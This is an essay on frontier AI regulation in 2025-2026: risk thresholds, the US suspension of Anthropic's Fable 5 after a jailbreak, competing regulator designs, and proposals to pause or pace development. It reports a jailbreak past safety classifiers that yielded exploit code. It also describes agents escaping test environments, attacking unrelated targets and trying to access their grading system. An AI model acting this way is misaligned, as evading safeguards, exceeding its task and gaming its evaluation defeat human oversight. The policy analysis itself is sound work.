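In a December 2025 podcast interview, summarised in Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, Russell argued that the chance of a catastrophe from AI should be below one in 100 million a year.

Shortform objects that it may be impossible to quantify such a risk precisely. Past experience can't confirm it either. Ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible with an annual risk of up to 26 per cent. Lowering that bound to Russell's figure would take 300 million years without one.

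Nuclear regulators face a similar problem, since they can't wait for a large sample of meltdowns. They break an accident down into steps, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing, and use failure records to estimate the probability of each. Nobody has a record of how often advanced AI systems deceive their developers without being caught, so applying this method to them would mean multiplying guesses together.

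The target is still useful as a statement of how much risk people should tolerate, and it shows how far current evidence falls short. But as a condition for approval, it would in effect ban any system that might cause a catastrophe until someone invents a kind of AI that experts can show is safe. Russell would presumably accept that, since he told the senators "so be it" about providers that could not meet a safety standard.

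### What to do when the evidence falls short

A regulator can refuse approval to one developer that lacks the evidence its competitors have produced, and the rest of the industry can continue. If no developer can produce that evidence, the regulator must either refuse all the models, which amounts to the undeclared pause described in the first section, or approve them without it, which makes the standard meaningless.

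For many uses, a regulator could take a middle course and approve only what the evidence supports. Rabanser and colleagues argue that requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be a good assistant if a person checks its work, but should not act alone. A regulator could therefore let a model draft refunds before letting it issue them, and require a person to confirm anything irreversible, such as deleting a database.

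The regulator could also let use grow in stages. A model might go to 1,000 customers, then 10,000, with a review in between. This works well for failures that people notice and can put right. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why it works badly for disasters. After a million clean tasks, the chance of getting through the next 99 million without a failure is

1 million / (1 million + 99 million) = 1 per cent.

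Dividing those 99 million tasks into small stages does not change that figure. It only lets the regulator stop after the first failure, which does not help if that failure is the disaster. The formula also assumes no prior knowledge of the model, so it is too pessimistic when there is other good evidence, such as a long record with similar models or a design that experts understand. Such evidence is likely to be limited for a new and more capable model.

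So the regulator's decision should depend mainly on whether people could recover from the failure. If they could, the regulator can accept a good safety case, limited release and close monitoring, even though the failure rate remains uncertain. It should refuse approval if people could not recover and testers cannot rule out that the model has the dangerous ability. In such cases, it needs power over training and internal use as well as sales.

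A refusal of this kind has the same drawbacks as a slow drug approval or a national pause. Officials who must weigh these drawbacks alone, while facing a developer's lawyers, will be tempted to call weak evidence strong, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the reactor near Detroit. Legislators could make this less likely by passing a law that requires officials to refuse approval when evidence about an irreversible harm is missing.

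The regulator would then have to tell developers what evidence would change its mind, and should publish this before anyone applies. For Heron, the evidence might be 300,000 failed attacks on its combined safeguards by testers the developer did not choose. If officials can't yet describe sufficient evidence, they should say so publicly and fund research into better tests. Otherwise the refusal becomes a pause with no way to end, which is the fault critics found in the 2023 pause proposals.

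## How the United States halted a model without a regulator in 2026, then considered creating one

In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's AI models off the market three days after their release. It had no AI regulator and no law written for the purpose, so it used export law. Ten days earlier President Trump had signed an order that left pre-release safety checks voluntary.

### The restricted model and the voluntary order

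In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to put on general sale. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software under Project Glasswing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

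No law required Anthropic to hold the model back, and a less cautious company could have sold it. White House officials drafted an executive order on vetting such models and invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

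The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a scheme with these steps:

1. The government develops classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer of a covered model can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
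3. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

The tests cover only hacking, so the scheme leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. It also gives officials no power to refuse a model, since section 3(c) states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set the scheme up, and Anthropic released its next models seven days into that period.

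### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. Before the launch, Anthropic tested these safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

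Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, nevertheless found a "jailbreak", a way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government heard about their report. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere in the world could use either model. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

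The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw Fable, and used export controls only after it refused. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws, and its statement does not mention a request to fix the fault or withdraw Fable.

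Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result. But another developer could easily check them, because some of the models came from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot.

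The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls. Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

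Customers had lost access for 18 days. The loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to search their software for tools that might send requests to the banned models unnoticed.

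### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls what American companies may send abroad. It can use a private "is informed" letter to tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein writes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

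The legal basis for the order was a poor fit. Lutnick cited a military intelligence rule that applies to users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer in Paris who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and had said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

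The department's best reply is that a foreign rival could send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, which a skilled engineer can sometimes do. Yet under the rules, giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

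Rozenshtein finds the legal theory at least plausible, because a model's answers might be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. But in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted whether existing law covered it. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued over the restriction. The government lifted the controls a week later, before the legal question was any clearer.

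Relying on export law also limited what the government could stop. An American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign criminal can, but the letter restricted only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, it could have kept selling Fable to Americans. The letter did not stop the company from training a stronger model, though it kept foreign staff from using the existing ones.

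The Food and Drug Administration relied on a similar technicality to seize sulfanilamide in 1937, and Congress gave it proper authority the following year.

### The government's explanation

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, who had tested the model, and whether other models had the same ability. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the fault, what would persuade officials to lift the restriction, and who would decide.

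Lutnick answered little of this in his letter of 26 June. He reported "significant progress", said the department had evaluated "diversion risks", and found that appropriate safeguards were in place for the approved organisations. He also reserved the right to change the restrictions again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

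Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member asked him about a news story that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm the story but said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." The decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which BIS did not carry out. Kessler said assessing models was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute.

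This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is right, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the letter treated as inadequate. CAISI may have changed its view after it saw the Amazon report, or Anthropic may have summarised it too favourably. Outsiders would need to see CAISI's assessment to know.

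Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter. An ordinary export licence application goes to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, but an "is informed" letter doesn't require their approval. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not equate to "more national security".

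The government's existing dispute with Anthropic was another reason to want an explanation. Earlier in the year it had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court when the export order came. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. That doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, and they may have had good evidence about the jailbreak, but the government couldn't easily show that its motives were proper without giving its reasons.

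### OpenAI agrees to wait

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed. The next day it released Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, to about 20 companies that the government had approved. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reports that officials were interested in Sol's abilities in biology and coding as well as cybersecurity, although the June order mentioned only cybersecurity.

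OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman describing "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and calling the government's technical abilities "impressive". But Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the company had objected that the government's demands were excessive for the problems it had found.

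OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). That was legally true, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products overnight, so it had good reason not to refuse. Kessler later told the House that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

Voluntary rules backed by a threat worked for British fertility clinics, but the clinics had a licensing body. An American developer in July 2026 did not know how capable a model had to be before officials would intervene, or what evidence would satisfy them.

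### Whether speed mattered more

In June 2026 the US government acted three days after Fable's release, and Anthropic complied within hours. The European Union, by contrast, had spent more than five years acquiring the power to recall a model. The US response is a counterexample to the argument, made by supporters of building a regulator early, that a government without one will be too slow when danger appears.

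Someone could reasonably conclude that speed mattered more than procedure. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks believed, each day of consultation would have given attackers another day to use it. Publishing the evidence might have taught more people the technique. Officials also got results, since Anthropic had a better classifier within 18 days and OpenAI changed Sol before its general release. A regulator that had to consult three departments and hold a hearing might have achieved less.

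That argument depends on the danger being real, which outsiders still can't judge. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government removed Fable for something older models could also do and left those models on sale, whereas a general pause would at least have treated competitors alike. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak.

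Published criteria would have helped even in an emergency. Anthropic fixed the technique in the Amazon report because it assumed this was the problem. Nobody had told it in advance how often a safeguard was allowed to fail, so it could not have tested against that limit before launch. If blocking 99 per cent of attempts was good enough on 30 June, officials could have announced a similar threshold before 9 June.

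Officials could also have decided before the release. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks, so it already had the early access that the June order was meant to provide. But no official had to approve or object by a set date. An objection before the launch would have delayed a product that nobody relied on yet, whereas the letter interrupted work that had already begun.

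Anthropic could apply for a licence but had no stated finding to dispute. Fable could have stayed offline during a quick appeal. A law could let officials withdraw a model immediately and require them to give reasons to an independent panel within, say, five days. The panel could hear secret evidence and publish only its decision.

The episode therefore suggests that a government without a regulator isn't helpless, but it also strengthens the case for having one. The need to act quickly is a reason to give a regulator emergency powers, which can be combined with rules about evidence and appeal. Relying on export law again would be risky because a court might reject the legal theory, and the next company might know its users' nationalities.

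### Four designs for a regulator

By mid-July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before their public release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a body that could limit access to models it found too dangerous, and that officials privately admitted they could not leave the industry entirely alone.

#### Amodei and the aviation model

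Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June, a few days before Lutnick's letter. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the important ones. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose information. Mythos Preview convinced him that disclosure was no longer enough and that government action was already at least a year behind the technology.

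Amodei wants a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Every model above a threshold of computing power would need an outside test for four risks:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could block or reverse a release on those grounds alone, with protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private firms it authorises, as in Bova and colleagues' model of regulatory markets. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

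#### Hassabis and the industry body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a different plan on 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The plan is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by stockbrokers that writes and enforces rules for them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

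Developers would at first submit models to the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the process had been shown to work, they would have to submit models before releasing them in the United States. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. If the body found a major risk, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis's proposal could therefore include a conditional pause, although it would need to specify what would trigger the slowdown and how it would end.

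Hassabis wanted the body to open within months, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan.

#### The Treasury and Sunstein

Bloomberg reported three days later that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. People familiar with the plan said it would give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Sacks thought pushing for government approval of models was one way America was "tying itself in knots" while China caught up. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a strong and cheaper Chinese model.

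In September the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a commission of about five members in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026). The commission could investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to review by the courts. Sunstein was unsure whether it should also license models or take its funding from the industry.

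| Design | Legal basis | Funding | Review period | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Executive order, voluntary for developers | Government | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None |
| Amodei | New law | Not stated | Compulsory, length not stated | Yes, for four risks |
| Hassabis | Private body under federal supervision | Industry | Up to 30 days before release | None at first, then a condition of release in the US |
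| Treasury plan | Body reporting to the SEC | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sunstein | Act of Congress | Possibly industry | Not stated | Emergency orders, possibly licences |

Amodei's design comes closest to approval regulation. Each design would apply mainly when a company releases a model, so it could miss dangers that arise during training or internal testing. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that same July.

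### Five problems the designs have to solve

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy identify five unresolved questions about an American regulator in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen and Tabassi previously worked on AI for the NSA and for the government's standards institute. The piece is mainly about the FINRA model, but its questions are also useful for judging the other designs.

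**Independence.** Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings were often far too generous. An AI company that pays its own tester would give the tester a similar reason to be lenient. Hassabis's plan and the private version of Amodei's both carry this risk. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but public members can also have conflicts of interest. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. A compulsory levy on every developer would be safer than letting each company choose and pay its tester, because testers could not win business by being lenient.

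**National security.** A regulator with early access to every frontier model would be one of the most valuable targets for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. A government agency would probably handle both problems better than a private body, since it already has secure buildings and staff with clearances. But if an intelligence agency takes over, the public may learn as little as it did in June. Sunstein suggests that the commission's first report could have a classified and a public version.

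**Legitimacy.** The company heads want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Allies may be reluctant to accept standards from an American organisation funded by American companies, especially after an order that cut off their citizens without explanation. The American public may not trust the organisation either if it ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Amodei would deliberately limit the government's blocking power to four risks, which would make political abuse harder but leave jobs, privacy and inequality to other laws.

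**Access and talent.** Companies now decide what evaluators may see, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Hassabis's plan would begin with the same weakness, while Amodei's would make testing compulsory from the start. Evaluators also need enough qualified people to use the access they get. The previous section's hypothetical model, Heron, needed 300,000 failed attacks to support the claim about its safeguards. At five minutes each, checking the results would take 25,000 hours, or about 150 experts working full-time throughout the 30-day review.

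**Measurement.** Nobody has a settled way to test frontier models, but Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started on one small part of the problem, a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scores four things:

1. how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with
3. how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
4. how easily someone can find it

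By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first two. It would probably score higher on the third, since the method mostly involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Using this scale, Commerce could have explained why it disagreed, or found that it had little reason to act. But the companies drafting the standard would also have to meet it, so a regulator should test the scale before adopting it.

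Nguyen and colleagues do not think these problems justify delay. Asking a regulator to solve all of them before it opens would be odd, since drug regulators developed their methods while operating. But the founding law has to settle money and access, and the companies will resist changing them later.

### Whether a president could dismiss the regulators

Sunstein's design also has a constitutional problem. Congress has often created independent agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and allowed the president to dismiss their members only for a stated reason such as neglect of duty. This protection was meant to let members make unpopular decisions without losing their jobs. Opponents argue that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses that power.

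Sunstein writes that the Supreme Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. Congress therefore probably could not make an AI commission independent. Sunstein suggests that the president instead publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause. No court could enforce the promise, but breaking it would hurt the president politically.

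Protecting the members of an AI commission from dismissal would make it harder for a president to change its findings. The commission might find a fault in a model from a company the president favoured, or find nothing wrong with one from a company the Pentagon was fighting in court. A president who could dismiss the members could keep replacing them until the commission changed its finding.

A body like FINRA would avoid part of this problem because the president does not appoint its staff. But its authority would come from the SEC, and if Sunstein's reading is right, a president can probably dismiss the SEC's members too. A president could therefore still put political pressure on the body through the SEC.

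Congress can provide other protections without making an agency independent. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, is part of the executive branch and has a single head, but people can still challenge its rules in court. A law could similarly give AI developers the protections that Anthropic lacked in June by requiring a regulator to publish its criteria, apply them to every developer, give written reasons and defend its decisions before a judge.

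### The order that stalled

During the summer, officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled.

Even if signed, the order could not have given the new body powers that Congress had not granted, so the body would have had to rely on voluntary cooperation or on existing laws such as export controls. A later president could also have cancelled the order in a day, as Trump did with President Biden's order on AI. But the body could have started hiring and working on tests under the order, which would have saved time if Congress acted later.

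In October the June order was still the government's framework for frontier models, and the Federation of American Scientists was proposing improvements. The government had published no criteria for choosing the trusted partners, who get a powerful model before everyone else. One proposal was for the standards institute to write criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a hospital or power company could find out whether it qualified.

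## The return of proposals to stop or slow development, 2025 to December 2026

Calls to stop or slow AI development returned while plans for an American regulator stalled. Campaigners revived the calls in 2025. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies and the chief executive of Anthropic joined in, though most of them wanted something milder than a halt.

### The case for stopping

In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* set out a plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction by default. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They would then use it to pause development briefly, and spend part of the pause planning a moratorium that might last decades.

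To build an Off Switch, governments would need to know where the advanced chips are and what their owners do with them. The institute argues that even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want an Off Switch, since it would also help against terrorism. Much of the design is still open, and the paper lists about 400 research questions, many of them about how to enforce a halt.

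In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a one-sentence statement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support. These two conditions replace the minimum pause length in the 2023 letter, which gave no clear test for resuming development. The statement doesn't say who would decide whether scientists agree. The ban would also be hard to apply before a training run, because a developer can't be sure how capable the model will be.

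Some supporters of a halt want one soon even if today's models are not yet very dangerous. They argue that governments can't stop an industry at exactly the right moment, and that people are bad at things they have never done before. They say a first pause would make a second easier, because there would already be trained inspectors, monitoring equipment and a public that had seen a government do it.

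That is plausible, but a halt produces institutions only if somebody uses the time to build them, and a pause that seemed pointless afterwards could make the next one harder. During the pandemic, governments learned how to produce vaccines quickly, but opponents of lockdowns also learned how to organise. The suspension of Fable in June 2026 is mixed evidence too. It showed that the US government could take a model off the market in an afternoon, but it left the government with no published criteria and no new inspectors.

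These proposals call for a halt first, to allow time to build permanent institutions, whereas the case for building a regulator in advance has the government set up the body first and stop a system later, if it ever has to. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes this position most plainly in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

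The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan only partly reverses the order, because someone has to build the Off Switch before it can be used. The switch would require chip records, inspectors and legal powers, which are most of what a regulator would need.

### The staff letter

In late July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes its claim that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, and OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support from their official accounts.

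The letter called for building the means to slow down, but not yet for slowing down. Some signatories wanted very little slowing. In a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, one of these signatories, explained that they had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "much faster than even today's". This makes sense if AI systems are about to take over most AI research, because progress might then become ten times faster than it is today, and pacing could hold it to three times.

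### Rationing computing power

A week later the AI Futures Project published a set of options for doing this within the United States. One of the authors was Thomas Larsen, who had proposed a licensing agency in 2023. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest starting with the simplest option and moving to better ones as the government learns how to run them:

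1. a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally
2. minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for safety research
3. a rule that companies may use only older models to automate AI research
4. a limit on the total risk that a company may create, as judged by outside assessors

They treat the second and third as alternatives. As an example of the second, they suggest that a company use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. If both shares apply to the total, a company with 100,000 chips must use at least 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for safety, which leaves at most 5,000 for everything else, including training stronger models. If the company previously used half its chips for research and training, that is at least a tenfold cut.

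Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check how it used the chips. The company would have to publish all the code and results from the 25,000 safety chips, with few exceptions, so the auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety, which is often arguable. If the company cheated by using those chips to make its models more capable, its competitors would benefit too.

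The rule gets weaker as algorithms improve. At the rate Larsen assumed in 2023, 5,000 chips would do the work of

5,000 × 2.5^*t*

chips after *t* years, and the tenfold cut would be gone after two and a half. It would probably take longer in practice, since researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure the models' capabilities regularly and adjust the shares. That takes a permanent staff with access to unreleased models, or in other words a regulator.

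Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best option if a government could run it well, but accept that it is the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious one. Their example is a rule requiring companies to create less than a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month. A steady 1 per cent a month comes to about 11 per cent a year, roughly 11 million times Stuart Russell's target. Nobody can yet measure such a risk, so assessors could reach very different answers about the same company.

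### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

Dario Amodei had been asking for a regulator since June. On 12 September he went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He says studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Belrose made much the same objection in the 2023 debate. Amodei believes it no longer applies, because researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from current models. He estimates that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

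Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research, so progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face. They worked as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to access the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that are equally misaligned could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

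That forecast is a guess by someone whose company sells these systems. The incident is still better evidence than anything available in 2023, when people who wanted a pause had to argue from what future models might do. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had also escaped internal test environments over the summer.

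Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that those governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a halt, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe development was possible.

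### Five principles and who would enforce them

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them in detail. Amodei says who should do some of the measuring and enforcing, but a legislator would have to specify the rest, as the table does.

| Principle | Who would measure | Who would enforce |
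|---|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | The company, with sensitive details going to evaluators or regulators | A regulator able to punish missing or false reports |
| Compulsory testing and auditing | Government agencies or private testers they license | The government, which could block a release, a training run or internal use |
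| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, with access roughly like an employee's | A regulator able to punish a company that shuts them out |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Evaluators who can see how staff use each new model | An agency that could also lengthen the wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Testers who compare a model's capabilities with its safeguards | An agency able to block models whose safeguards lag behind |

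Every row of the last column includes somebody with legal power. Amodei also wants a defined process for deciding whether to block a model, "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". What happened to his own company in June fits that description.

#### The waiting period

The speed limit is the newest of the five. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build the next one.

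A simple calculation shows what the wait would do. Suppose a company's existing model doubles the speed of its research compared with unaided staff, and its new model would triple it. During a 90-day wait the company gets 180 days' worth of unaided work done instead of 270. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 90 days' worth in 30 days. In general, if the wait is *w* days and the old and new models multiply the speed of research by *a* and *b*, the delay is

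*w* × (1 − *a*/*b*).

A 14-day wait would delay this company's research by less than five days. But if the new model made research ten times as fast as the old one did, a 90-day wait would delay it by 81 days. The rule therefore hardly slows ordinary progress but greatly slows a runaway process. It also means that a new model could take over from the old one only about four times a year, however capable the models became.

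Lifland used a much more detailed model and estimated modest delays. If the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland supports the rule but wants a longer wait, and he and his colleagues had earlier suggested nine months.

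The rule's weak point is the word "significantly". A company could divide a 63 per cent improvement into ten successive steps of 5 per cent and argue that none of them was significant.

Ben Lorica, a technology writer sceptical of new regulation, raises the more basic problem of definition. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he asks whether recursive self-improvement includes using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or using an agent to run experiments and pick the best results. He isn't sure what a ban would prohibit without an enforceable definition.

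A waiting period would partly answer Lorica's objection. The law wouldn't need to define when AI-assisted research becomes self-improvement, because the restriction would depend on the model's age. But an evaluator would still have to tell whether an engineer who asked the new model for help with code was doing research on future models or working on the company's website. Lorica accepts short delays for safety testing.

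#### What to measure

People who agree on almost everything else disagree about the fifth principle. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, but prefers to block models that lack matching safeguards. This would give companies a reason to make their models safer, because they could then move ahead. He suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was necessary.

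Lifland prefers limits on computing power for now because the science of assessing risk is so poor that he expects officials to face contested judgements about every model. Counting chips is cruder, but two auditors who count the same chips should get the same answer. Given how weak the evidence of reliability is, Lifland is probably right about the next year or two. Amodei's method creates better incentives and will become more attractive as testing improves.

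In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, pretraining loss. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Loss is often expressed as "perplexity". A perplexity of eight means the model is as unsure about the next word as if it had to choose between eight equally likely ones. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits based partly on loss and pause at each limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

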